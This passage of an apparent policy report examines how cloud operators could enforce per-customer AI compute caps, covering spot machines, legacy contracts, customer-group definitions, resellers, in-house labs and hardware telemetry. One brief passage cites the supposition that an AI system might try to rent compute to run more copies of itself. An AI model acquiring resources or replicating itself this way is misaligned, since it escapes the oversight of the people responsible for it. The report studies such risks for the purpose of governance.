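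It is probably best to count running time at peak speed toward the cumulative cap, and every reserved chip, running or not, toward the concurrency cap. Otherwise, a customer with 5,000 reserved chips could start all of them within minutes if a check failed, and the operator would have sold the customer capacity that the customer wasn't allowed to use. For the company with backup chips, the regulator could allow a reservation that starts only when the main servers stop.

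Counting compute by running time also suits reservations that several teams share. AWS describes a data science team that books GPUs for two weeks and finishes in four days, while another team waits a week for chips. Since February 2026, customers have been able to share most Capacity Blocks between accounts in their organization, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts* (2026). If the block has 512 H100s, the two-week booking counts as 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP under possession, but the four days of work count as 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP under running time. If both teams' accounts belong to one customer, the second team's use adds to the same total. If they don't, each team's use should count toward the cap of the customer that ran the machines.

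### Counting spot machines

Spot machines perform the same calculations as any others, so they should count in full under both caps. Providers treat them more generously because spare chips cost little to rent out. Verma and colleagues report that high-priority quota costs more in Google's Borg. Lecture slides from the Illinois Institute of Technology add that users tend to buy more of this quota than they need, as insurance against shortages, which wastes machines. The unlimited lowest-priority quota mentioned earlier lets other jobs use the idle capacity.

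The gap this would leave in a legal cap depends on how many machines are idle. If an operator had 20,000 idle H100s over a weekend and gave them all to one low-priority customer, that customer could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in two days, more than three months' allowance. Counting spot chips at any discount would have a similar but smaller effect. At half weight, a customer could hold 2,000 spot chips under a cap of 1,000.

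### Whether interruptions limit training

A regulator could be less strict about spot machines if interruptions made large training runs impractical on them. Most large runs are vulnerable to interruptions because all the machines work in step, so losing one stops the rest until a replacement arrives or the software reorganises the job.

*Argus* (2026) uses list prices to estimate the loss for a job on 128 of Nvidia's older A100 chips across 16 servers, at about $12 per server-hour. If the job saves its progress every hour, losing one server can waste about $190 of computation, while saving a checkpoint costs cents. The experiments used a small set of images for training, and the paper claims no results for large models. It also notes that AWS's GPU spot machines are in the highest categories for interruption frequency and that larger jobs are interrupted more often.

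Interruptions could slow the largest runs considerably, but a run near the example cap of 1,000 chips could cope with them. Suppose the provider takes back each eight-GPU server once a month on average. A job on 1,000 chips uses 125 servers and loses about four a day. With hourly checkpoints, each loss wastes half an hour of work on average, or about two hours a day. Saving every ten minutes reduces the waste to about 20 minutes a day. A job on 10,000 chips would lose about 42 servers a day and waste around three and a half hours even with ten-minute checkpoints. Restarting and waiting for replacements would add to these figures.

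Jobs lose less to spot interruptions when their machines don't have to run in sync. *Spotlight* (2026) tests reinforcement learning for image-generating models, using spot GPUs to produce the images for training. The experiment cut the spot GPUs from eight to four for five seconds, between one and eight times in each round of training. Moving unfinished work to other machines shortened the rounds by up to 4.6% compared with redoing it. The system was tiny and the interruptions followed an artificial schedule, but training evidently continued even when lost work had to be redone.

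*ShuntServe* (2026) runs finished models on spot machines and finds the same weakness as in large training jobs. When a model is too big for one server, several servers process each request in turn, and losing one stalls them all. The system completed 32% more requests with both of its methods for handling interruptions than with neither. But for the larger model tested, Qwen3-32B, the advantage of spot over on-demand machines narrowed considerably. *SkyNomad* (2026) runs AI batch jobs on spot machines in several regions to reduce cost, which is one more reason for an operator to count across regions.

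Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task, suits spot machines well. *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (2025) uses LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The machines exchange only about 16.8 megabytes per training step, which a fast network link carries in under a millisecond, while the computation for a step can take ten seconds. Changing the number of machines after an interruption still takes some time.

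*RLBoost* (2025) trains a model on one or two reserved servers with eight H100s each and uses spot servers with two H100s each to generate the text the model learns from. The tests used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and replayed a record of real spot interruptions. A customer who did this on a large scale would use both reserved and spot capacity for one training run, so if the operator capped each pool separately, each cap would count only part of the run's compute.

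None of these experiments used thousands of chips, so they don't establish how well a frontier training run would survive on spot machines. A regulator would be unwise to count on interruptions to stop one. Providers take machines back when other customers want them, so interruptions are rarest when demand is low, which is also when a customer can get the most spare chips.

### Using spot terms to enforce the cap

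Spot rental could also help the operator because customers have already agreed that it may take the machines back. Suppose a customer holds 700 reserved chips and 300 spot chips and has 2 × 10^23 FLOP left in its allowance. At peak speed, it would run out in 2.3 days. If the operator takes back the spot chips, the reserved chips can run for 3.3 days, so the customer gets more use from the reserved capacity it has paid for.

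Spot terms could also limit the harm when regional systems approve requests simultaneously and together exceed the concurrency cap. The operator could rent out new machines on spot terms until all regions had compared their totals, then switch them to normal terms. If it had to take back 1,000 chips with two minutes' warning, the customer would gain at most 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP during the warning, about a hundredth of a percent of the monthly allowance. Providers would probably have to amend their terms to tell customers that the operator may also interrupt spot machines to enforce a cap, because AWS and Google describe these interruptions as a way to get capacity back when they need it.

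### Contracts signed before the cap

When a cap takes effect, some customers will already have the right to more chips than it allows. Capacity Blocks would cause little difficulty because customers can book them at most eight weeks ahead and for at most 26 weeks. Every block sold before the cap would therefore end within about eight months, unless the operator extended it. AWS has sold extensions since 2024 (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions*, 2024), so the rule would have to bar them.

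Multi-year contracts are a much bigger problem. If the regulator exempted them until they expired, a customer with 5,000 H100s and three years left could perform up to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the amount that most proposals would control. Other customers would rush to sign long contracts before the rule took effect. The regulator could prevent the rush by exempting only contracts signed before it announced the cap, but customers with existing contracts could still exceed the cap.

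Reducing the limit in steps helps less than it seems. Suppose this customer may hold 4,000 chips in the first quarter, 3,000 in the second and 2,000 in the third, before the cap of 1,000 applies. If the cumulative cap doesn't apply during the transition, the customer could perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in those nine months, seven times the EU's threshold for its most closely regulated models. It is safer to examine these customers before the cap takes effect and grant higher allowances only to those who qualify. The operator already knows who they are because it negotiated their contracts.

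A customer that doesn't qualify may still owe money for chips it can't use. Resale would reduce the loss, but a customer that rented out the chips itself would become an unlicensed cloud provider. The operator should take the chips back, rent them to other capped customers and credit the original customer with the income. AWS doesn't let customers transfer a capacity reservation to another account or cancel a Capacity Block, so a provider with these rules would have to change them.

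Resale works well when chips are scarce. In April 2026, Hindustan Times reported that an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, cost $4.08, up from $2.75 two months earlier. A customer who had agreed to pay the earlier price could have resold that time at a profit. But a strict cap would reduce demand from the largest customers, and prices could fall just as those customers tried to sell.

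Contracts can deal with some of this in advance through a change-of-law clause, which sets out what happens if a new law makes an agreement illegal or more expensive to carry out. Licence conditions could require operators to include one in every new contract. The clause would let the operator reduce a customer to the legal cap without paying damages, but require it to refund any prepaid time the customer loses. Older contracts without such a clause would be subject to general contract law, which differs between countries. Large cloud contracts are mostly confidential, so a regulator would have to ask operators how many already contain the clause before it could estimate the cost of a quick transition.

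## Who counts as one customer

A cap of 1,000 chips does little if a company can open ten accounts and rent 1,000 chips through each. The provider has to add together all the accounts that one person or company controls, but its ordinary records don't always show who controls an account. They list a name, an email address and a payment method, and the name may belong to a subsidiary, a contractor, or a reseller whose own customers the provider doesn't know.

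### Finding out who is behind an account

Banks have long had to find out who owns the companies they serve, and the most detailed proposal for cloud providers borrows from this practice. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that a provider keep a running total of each customer's computation and begin the checks before the customer reached a set level. They suggested initially setting that level at the amount used to train the largest models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, so that only a handful of customers would have to go through the checks.

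A company among those customers would have to give its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number and governing documents, and list its directors, senior managers and board members. For each beneficial owner, an individual who ultimately owns or controls the company, the provider would record the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an identity document. The provider would check all this against government registers, ask what the computing power was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to.

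After approving a customer, the provider would keep watching for new contracts and for usage that didn't fit the stated purpose. It would also report certain customers to the government, including those on sanctions lists, those with unclear funding, and those asking for far more computation than the leading models need.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency, defines a beneficial owner as anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of a company, directly or indirectly, or who exercises "substantial control" over it. If five founders own 20% each, none meets the ownership test, but the one who runs the company meets the control test.

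Heim and colleagues judge that customers can falsify much of the identity data a provider collects. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it, which removed most of the register's value for this purpose. Large customers are still hard to invent, because they need bank accounts, and their banks ask for the same documents. Egan and Heim also think there are few enough large customers for a government team to investigate companies individually and make spot checks.

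But the proposed threshold is much too high for a per-customer cap. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A customer who used the whole example allowance of 10^24 FLOP every month would reach that level after 20 months. Until then, the operator would not have checked who the customer was, so two such customers might be the same company. Identity checks for a cap have to begin well below the cap, which weakens the scheme's main attraction, that it affects few customers.

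One solution is to make the checks stricter as the customer grows. Egan and Heim suggest something similar when they discuss combining light checks on all cloud customers with thorough ones at the top. For the example cap, the steps could look like this:

| H100-equivalents held | What the operator checks | Most the customer can compute in 30 days at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | Name and a payment method that matches it | 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
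| 9 to 100 | Company registration and beneficial owners | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 101 to 1,000 | Also funding, purpose and any tenants | 10^24 FLOP (the cumulative cap) |

Eight chips make up one ordinary server, half of what the MIRI draft would let anyone own without monitoring. It would take 49 eight-chip accounts, all running day and night, to perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. This gap is real but expensive to exploit, and the operator can narrow it by grouping accounts that share a payer or an administrator, or that ask for a private network connection to one another. Egan and Heim think providers probably already look for single customers posing as several, because such customers also get around ordinary terms of service. The proposed US Cloud Security Act would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*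 (2026).

An account holder might be an AI system. Egan and Heim mention that an AI system might try to acquire computing power, for example to run more copies of itself, and want providers to make sure that whoever rents compute is a legitimate legal entity. An account that an AI agent opens on a company's behalf should count toward the company's cap.

### How futures markets and pharmacies add up one buyer's activity

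The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell goods such as corn at a later date, one trader may hold. These position limits are meant to stop anyone from cornering a market. Like a concurrency cap on compute, a position limit restricts how much one customer can hold at a time, and a trader could evade it by using several accounts, so the CFTC combines a trader's accounts when it applies the limit.

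The CFTC's aggregation rule, section 150.4 of its regulations, requires traders to add up the positions in every account whose trading they control or in which they hold an ownership interest of 10% or more. A trader who owns 10% of a company that holds 500 contracts has to count all 500. People who trade under an agreement, even an unspoken one, count as one person.

Ten percent is a low threshold, and on its own it would group together companies that trade independently. The rule therefore lets an owner leave a company out if neither knows of the other's trading decisions, they use separately developed trading systems, and they don't share the employees who make those decisions. The owner must file a notice with the CFTC claiming the exemption, which puts the work on the party that knows the facts. The CFTC can check the claims because brokers report large positions to it every day.

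The second system is closer to a cloud operator's problem in that the seller has to decide on the spot. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in cold medicines and also an ingredient for making methamphetamine. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 limits retail sales to 3.6 grams per buyer a day and purchases to 9 grams in 30 days. Someone who buys the daily limit every day reaches the 30-day limit on the third day, much as a customer with 1,000 chips uses up the example allowance in 11.6 days.

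Buyers have to show photo identification, and sellers have to keep a log. A paper log at one pharmacy doesn't include what the buyer bought at another, so many states have pharmacies use a shared electronic system, the National Precursor Log Exchange. The pharmacist enters the buyer's details, and the system adds up that person's purchases at all participating pharmacies and alerts the pharmacist if the sale would exceed a limit.

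In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that electronic tracking helped to enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of methamphetamine labs that police discovered. Several people would each buy a legal amount for the same producer, a practice known as smurfing, and some buyers used false identification. The number of labs fell after the sales restrictions took effect but rose again after 2007, partly because of these tactics. Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription instead, and GAO concluded that this appeared to have contributed to a fall in lab numbers there.

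The comparison with cold tablet purchases suggests that a shared database would not be enough. Each purchase was legal and most of the buyers were real people, so better identity checks would have caught only some of them. But recruiting buyers costs little when each one only has to buy a box of tablets. A month's allowance of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million at $5 per chip-hour, so an operator can reasonably ask a newly formed company where it got the money.

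Chips are also harder to pool than tablets. Ten customers with 1,000 chips each can't easily train one model together unless the operator connects their machines or the low-communication methods described earlier work at that scale. They can still divide up work that needs little communication, such as generating training data, and combine the results. The Oregon result suggests that large amounts should need approval in advance, with counting as a backstop. The tiered checks and the higher allowances for examined customers together do this.

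### A workable definition of a customer group

Existing rules draw the line between one company and two in very different places.

| Rule | Ownership that links two parties | What else links them |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC position limits | 10% | Control of trading, or an agreement to act together |
| FinCEN's beneficial owners | 25% | Substantial control |
| BIS rule on affiliates of listed companies | 50% | Nothing further |
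| BIS rule on remote access | Location of the ultimate parent company | Indirect access through an intermediary |

The affiliates rule extended export restrictions from listed companies to the companies they own. China restricted rare earth exports partly in response. As part of a truce in which China suspended those restrictions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, expects limits on cloud access to provoke retaliation too.

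A cap could combine these approaches:

1. Chips count against the person or company that decides what runs on them, and against everyone who controls that person or company.
2. Control means holding a majority of the votes, being able to appoint most of the board, or having a contract that gives the right to direct the computing.
3. A stake of 25% or more counts as control unless the owner shows that the two companies decide on their computing separately and share no models, training data or training staff.
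4. If several parties agree to build one model together, the operator adds up the chips they use for it as though they were one customer.
5. When a customer rents its chips out, they count against the tenant once the operator has the tenant's verified identity. Until then they count against the customer.

The operator then checks each request against the cap of every party it counts against. Here is how the rules work out for a cap of 1,000 chips:

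| Case | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Several accounts in one company | Accounts hold 500, 300 and 100; the third asks for 200 more | The operator refuses, because the company would hold 1,100 |
| Subsidiaries | Two sister companies hold 600 and 300; the second asks for 200 more | The operator refuses, because their parent would have 1,100 |
| Joint venture | Owners A and B hold 700 and 200; their half-and-half venture holds 250 and asks for 100 more | The operator refuses, because A would have 1,050 |
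| Shell company | A new company won't name its owners and asks for 200 | The operator limits it to 8 |
| Reseller | A reseller holds 2,400 and has identified the tenants of 1,700 | The other 700 count against the reseller |
| Cloud renting from a cloud | Cloud C rents 3,000 and names customers for 2,500 | The other 500 count against C |
| Operator's laboratory | The laboratory asks for 5,000 | It needs a higher allowance from the regulator |

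Accounts within one company are easy to count as one customer because the company is a single legal person. The operator can start with the company's own grouping of its accounts, such as an AWS Organization, but should check it against tax numbers and payment records because the customer created it. Treating a university as one customer can be harsh, since hundreds of research groups with no common plan would share 1,000 chips. The university would have to apply for a higher allowance.

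The definition follows control at each step in a chain of ownership. Suppose a woman owns 60% of company X, and X owns 40% of company Y. Multiplying the stakes gives her 24% of Y, just under the threshold, although she decides how X uses its 40%. Under the definition, Y counts toward X and X counts toward her, so both companies' chips go into her total.

The joint venture shows why chips should count only upwards, from a company to its owners. The venture's chips count toward both owner A's total and owner B's, but A's own chips don't count toward B's. If the operator merged all three into one group, they would hold 1,150 chips and already be over the cap. If B had another venture with company C, and C had one with company D, merging could leave much of an industry sharing one allowance.

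A softer rule would count half of the venture's chips against each owner. A's total would then be 875 (700 plus 175), and the operator would approve the request. But A could end up with a say over 1,050 chips, and with several ventures the excess would grow. The CFTC's practice of counting the whole position seems safer here too, though it discourages joint ventures between companies already near their caps. That is a real drawback in a field where small developers often pool resources.

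The 25% threshold is the least certain part of the definition. An investment fund that owns 30% of ten start-ups that each rent 150 chips would exceed the cap with a combined 1,500 chips, although it may never have discussed computing with any of them. Rule 3 lets the fund file a statement that it has not, as the CFTC does. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, so a 25% threshold would have presumed them to be one customer, while a 50% threshold would not. Lowering the threshold to 10% would catch more such arrangements, but ordinary investors would file many more statements that someone would have to review.

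Shell companies can hide their owners under any definition of a customer, so the operator has to decide how to treat a company whose owners it can't identify. The new BIS remote-access rule for exports deals with a similar problem. If a foreign data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, that raises a "red flag", and the chip seller is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it resolves the matter, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Similarly, a company that doesn't prove who owns it should stay at the lowest tier, however good its credit. A shell company with convincing false papers would still pass this check.

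### Resellers and clouds that rent from other clouds

Much AI computing reaches its user through at least one intermediary. Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia, and that the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. By Harithas's conversion, those B200s are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, enough to pass 10^25 FLOP in three and a half days at peak speed. Such rentals were legal under US law when Tan wrote in May 2026, but BIS has since claimed that a 2023 rule already forbade those in which a Chinese company was the data center's main user.

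The November 2026 rule covers computing access provided through an intermediary, according to the National Law Review. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract. A chip seller has to obtain the data center's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers, to show that it did not know of a forbidden use.

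The rule also covers changes of use after the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A cap needs to cover them too, since a customer that rented chips for itself in January may be subletting them by June. A January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register had already put a similar condition on sales to China, requiring buyers of certain chips to screen their customers and block unauthorized remote access.

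The new rule still leaves a large gap because it doesn't apply to data centers inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would close it by extending the legal definition of an export to remote access. BIS could then require cloud companies at home and abroad to verify their buyers and the end users behind them, with civil and criminal penalties. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but by mid-November the Senate had not, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

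The bill would authorize BIS to write rules and leave the hard definitions to it. Tan points out that BIS would have to decide which companies count as restricted, and that anonymous shell companies and training spread over several data centers would make it hard for providers to identify them. He suggests applying strict checks to companies already on the US government's lists and their affiliates, and auditing any renter that passes a certain amount of compute. The audits matter more for a general cap, because it applies to every customer.

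In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling cloud providers to do at least 51% of their business with customers outside China. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* adds that the condition applies only to future contracts and that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. Accounts differ on what the percentage refers to. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as a share of revenue, while *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a share of services sold. ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports a 50% ceiling on the GPUs rented to Chinese companies.

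The choice of measure could decide whether a provider meets the condition. Imagine a cloud that rents 6,000 GPUs to Chinese customers at $2 an hour and 4,000 to others at $4. The Chinese customers bring in 43% of its revenue but have 60% of its GPUs, so it passes a test based on revenue and fails one based on GPU count. On any of these measures, the condition limits a provider's mix of customers but sets no separate limit on any single customer. A cloud with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to one Chinese company.

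Under Rule 5, a reseller reports each tenant's verified identity and chip count to the operator, which adds those chips to whatever the tenant rents directly. Chips without an identified tenant count toward the reseller's own total, so it has a strong reason to report. A large reseller with a lot of unsold stock would probably need an operator's licence itself. If the operator treated resellers like any other customer, each could rent only 1,000 chips in total, which would more or less end reselling. If it ignored resellers, a tenant could exceed the cap by renting 600 chips directly and 500 through a reseller.

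The same rule works for longer chains. If cloud A rents chips to cloud B, which rents them to cloud C, then the chips count against C's customers only if C identifies those customers to B and B passes the information to A. If the information isn't passed all the way up, the chips count against the last company whose identity the operator has verified. Each chip counts against one user (and whoever controls that user), no matter how many companies resold it.

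Resellers won't like giving their customer lists to a supplier that may also be a competitor. Nvidia ran into this problem in the summer of 2026 with a program in which it promised to rent capacity in newly built data centers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some of the clouds involved to lease only to customers it approved, which irritated partners, and that people inside Nvidia worried about antitrust law. Nvidia denied pausing the program.

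It would help if a regulator or another neutral body verified each customer group once and gave it a code. The reseller would then send codes and chip counts to the operator, without names. Finance adopted a similar code after the 2008 crisis, the 20-character legal entity identifier, whose public records can include a company's parent. Customer group codes would also help when one customer rents from several operators.

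Large providers also rent from each other. Google has reportedly rented data center capacity from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Those chips count toward Google's cap if it trains its own models on them, and toward its cloud customers' caps if it rents them out. As the operator, xAI would have to keep asking Google how it was using the chips, since Google could change the use without moving any machines.

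Some intermediaries sell work instead of chips. Legal 500 raises the case of a company that trains models for a restricted client, which never logs in to a machine. Under rule 1 the chips count against the contractor, because it decides what runs. If the contract gives the client the right to direct the training, the chips count against the client too. A contractor using 200 chips for each of 20 clients would be at 4,000 chips, far above the cap. The operator could treat such a contractor as a reseller if the contractor identifies its clients, gives them the finished models and keeps no copies. However, the operator can't see whether the contractor has deleted its copies.

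### The operator's own laboratory

Some operators use their own chips to develop AI, and Heim and colleagues want rules to cover this use. Egan and Heim are more tentative. They say it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and keep records of their own AI computing, but they call for more research and expect that the US government would need new legal authority to cover such use.

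Under the definition above, the operator is a customer, and the chips it uses for itself count toward its cap. Suppose an operator owns 200,000 chips. Customers rent 150,000, another 20,000 are idle, and the company uses 30,000 for its search engine, its advertising and its AI laboratory. Its holding is 30,000, thirty times the cap. The idle chips are available to rent, so they shouldn't count until someone starts or reserves them, but the laboratory must not be able to start them without going through the same admission control as everyone else. Google's Borg already assigns quotas to the company's internal users, so this requires little new technology.

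Every operator of this size would need a higher allowance, and since an operator can't examine itself, the regulator would have to do it. The regulator should also set separate allowances for the company's products and its laboratory. Under a single allowance of 30,000 chips, the company could move 10,000 from advertising to a training run overnight without exceeding any limit. Separate allowances would require it to request the move, which would leave a record for an inspector. Heim and colleagues give the example of withholding compute from a large training run until the developer has notified the government. This could also work inside a company, although the person refusing the request would be a coworker of the person making it.

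An operator could also turn its laboratory into a separate company. According to National Law Review, BIS anticipated the equivalent in export control and wrote in the preamble to its remote-access rule that ownership checks are meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the operator kept 25% or more of the new company, or a contract that let it direct the research, the laboratory's chips would still count against the operator. If it sold its whole stake and kept no such rights, the laboratory would become an ordinary customer with a cap of 1,000 chips and would have to apply to the regulator for more.

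## What an operator can bound without seeing the workload

Cloud operators normally don't look at their customers' code or data. Their terms of service rule it out unless the customer agrees, the law compels it or the operator needs access to keep the machines running. A cap can work anyway, because an operator can calculate the most a customer could have computed without knowing what the customer ran. The argument comes from Heim and colleagues and has four steps:

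1. The operator knows which chips a customer had and for how long.
2. A chip cannot run faster than its peak speed.
3. Chips, time and peak speed multiplied together therefore give the most the customer can have computed on the operator's machines.
4. Any single job is part of that total, so no job can have been larger.

Heim and colleagues call estimates of how much compute a customer has used "compute accounting". A theoretical estimate uses only the number of chips, the hours they were used, and the performance listed on their data sheet. An empirical estimate uses readings from the hardware, such as how busy the chips were.

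The theoretical estimate also includes an assumed average utilization. This makes it more realistic, but it is no longer an upper bound, because some customers run more efficiently than average. An operator enforcing a cap should leave the utilization factor out.

### Whether the steps hold

The operator's software assigns the machines and records when each rental starts and ends. Operators already keep these records for billing, and Heim and colleagues think it would be highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter them.

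Bills are good evidence because customers check them, but customers only look for overcharges. If a fault left 200 chips off a bill, the customer would have no reason to report it, and the error could let the customer exceed a cap undetected. Bills may also omit free credits and the operator's own use. An inspector should therefore start with the log from the software that assigns machines and use the bills as a cross-check. This would require access to the operator's systems, since no major provider publishes its exact procedures for measuring usage.

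A chip's peak speed is a physical limit, but it depends on the number format, so a count based on the 16-bit peak is too low for a customer who trains with shorter numbers. The operator has to use the peak speed in the chip's fastest format to get an upper bound on operations. Otherwise the regulator has to allow for the difference when it sets the cap.

A single job can't use more compute than the customer's total, provided that total covers all of the customer's accounts and goes back far enough to include every month in which a paused job could have resumed. The total leaves out any computation on machines the operator doesn't control.

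### How loose the bound is

At the 34% utilization that Heim and colleagues assume for a very large training run, the upper bound is about 2.9 times the real figure. As utilization rises from 20% to 60%, the range given earlier for training language models, the bound falls from 5 times the real figure to 1.7 times.

If a customer holds 1,000 H100s for ten days, the upper bound on its compute is 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At 34% utilization, the chips performed 2.9 × 10^23. If half of that went into answering users' questions and the rest into one training run, the run used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the bound.

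With a loose upper bound on compute, the regulator never misses a run that is over the limit. But the bound overcounts what honest customers use, so they use up their allowance before they have done the permitted amount of work.

The operator can sometimes get a tighter bound on a single job without measuring anything, because it built the network and knows which servers can exchange data quickly. If the 1,000 chips are in four clusters of 250 with only slow links between them, a conventional training run can use at most 250 of them. The low-communication training methods described earlier weaken this inference, so it is more a clue than a limit. Operators also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which can show whether machines elsewhere are taking part in a job.

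### Measurements that could tighten it

Nvidia's GPUs continuously report readings about themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of them, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server. Collecting them once a second doesn't noticeably slow the customer's program.

An operator can't use the "GPU utilization" reading to measure how much computation a chip has done, because Nvidia defines it as the share of time in which any program was running on the chip. A chip that spends most of a minute waiting for data from memory can show 100% while performing a small fraction of the operations it could.

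Performance counters are more accurate. These circuits on the chip count the instructions it executes, and some distinguish between number formats, so an operator could add up the operations directly. Heim and colleagues note that collecting this much information about one customer would be unusual and that the terms of service would have to cover it. Some tools for reading the counters are also too slow for normal use. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring system built on one of Nvidia's profilers that makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

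The operator can also estimate computation from the traffic between a chip and its memory, but it has to assume how many operations the program performs for each byte it loads. That number varies a lot between programs.

Traffic between servers can show which machines are working on the same job, which helps an operator divide a customer's total compute among its jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers physically tapping the connections between servers. These carry around 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to tap than the links between individual chips, but they reveal less about what each chip is doing. Tapping the links between chips would be very difficult, partly because they carry terabytes per second.

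The operator supplies the electricity and can use power draw to tell whether reserved machines are working, since a busy server uses much more power than an idle one. Power draw doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations, partly because moving data also takes energy. Heim and colleagues think calibrating the measurements for each type of chip could improve estimates of the operation count.

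Even a perfect count of operations would give only an upper bound on a particular job, because some of the operations may belong to other work. If the count is too low, the customer can use more computation than the cap allows, which can't happen when the operator assumes the hardware always runs at peak speed.

### Virtual machines, whole servers and customers' own chips

What an operator can measure also depends on how much of the machine the customer controls.

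Many customers rent virtual machines. The operator runs a hypervisor, a program that divides a physical server into virtual machines and keeps them separate. The customer controls the software inside its virtual machine but not the hypervisor or the hardware. Heim and colleagues think operators can collect chip-level readings in this setting with existing tools, and some already do so to improve their service.

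A customer can also rent a whole server without a hypervisor, which is called bare metal. The customer then runs all the software, including what reads the GPU's counters, and could send the operator false numbers or old readings from a different job. The operator still knows which server it handed over and when, controls the network, and can measure the server's power use from outside.

The calculation fails for colocation, where customers install their own chips in space they rent from the operator. The operator supplies power, cooling and perhaps an internet connection, but it doesn't assign the chips and may not know how many there are.

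An operator could try to estimate a customer's maximum compute from its power supply. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a customer with a one-megawatt connection could run about 100 such servers, or 800 H100s. A server with eight B200s draws around 14 kilowatts, so the same connection could support about 71 of these, equivalent to roughly 1,300 H100s. The estimate therefore depends on knowing the most efficient chip the customer could have obtained.

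Requiring an inventory of colocated hardware would be more reliable. The operator would record the model and serial number of every accelerator that enters or leaves the building. It would count each one toward the customer's concurrency cap and count its usage as if it ran at peak speed day and night, unless the power meter showed that the server was off. Since only a licensed operator may hold more than the legal limit of chips, an operator that lets customers bring their own chips should have to account for them under its licence.

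| What the operator wants to know | Virtual machine | Whole rented server | Customer's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | From its own records | From its own records | Only from an inventory and power readings |
| Chip counters | Readable with existing tools | Only through the customer's software | Only through the customer's software |
| Traffic between servers | Readable | Readable | Readable if the operator runs the network |
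| Power draw | Readable | Readable for each server | Readable for each rack or power connection |

Better chips could change the last two columns. Rahman and Tajdari want a protected way to read the counters, signed messages so that nobody can replace the readings on the way to the inspector, and a check that the monitoring software is genuine. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tries to do without trusted counters by separately measuring timing and memory on the chip, which change when other work is using it. These measurements can reveal that a chip is busy, but a bound at peak speed already assumes it is.

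### Telling what kind of job is running

To enforce a cap that applies only to training, the operator must work out which jobs are training. This is called workload classification, and it means inferring the kind of job from measurements taken outside the customer's code and data.

The size of a rental is the simplest clue to its workload. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered a customer much more likely to be planning large-scale training if it asked for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network. But a 1,000-chip cap keeps every customer well below that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also casts doubt on using size to verify agreements between countries, because a single customer could divide a large job into small ones that look harmless.

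If size can't distinguish training from inference, the operator has to look at the pattern of activity. Training keeps the chips steadily busy, and the servers exchange data in regular patterns. Inference activity depends on when users send requests. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes GPUs that switch rapidly between computing heavily to read a request, using less power to produce the answer, and waiting.

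Training and inference also differ in the power use of whole clusters. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of power capacity spare, because its chips reach their peaks together, while inference left about 21%. Traffic inside a server may be less useful for telling them apart, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, since both spread a model over several chips.

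#### The MIT Supercloud result

The most cited accuracy figure is about 95%, for telling apart jobs from ten model architectures, including image recognition networks and language models. It comes from a dataset that Tang, Chen and colleagues published in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) to encourage research on the problem. The dataset has 26 categories, counting variants of the ten architectures. The researchers ran 3,430 AI jobs on an MIT cluster and labelled them by hand. Each server had two V100s, an older Nvidia chip.

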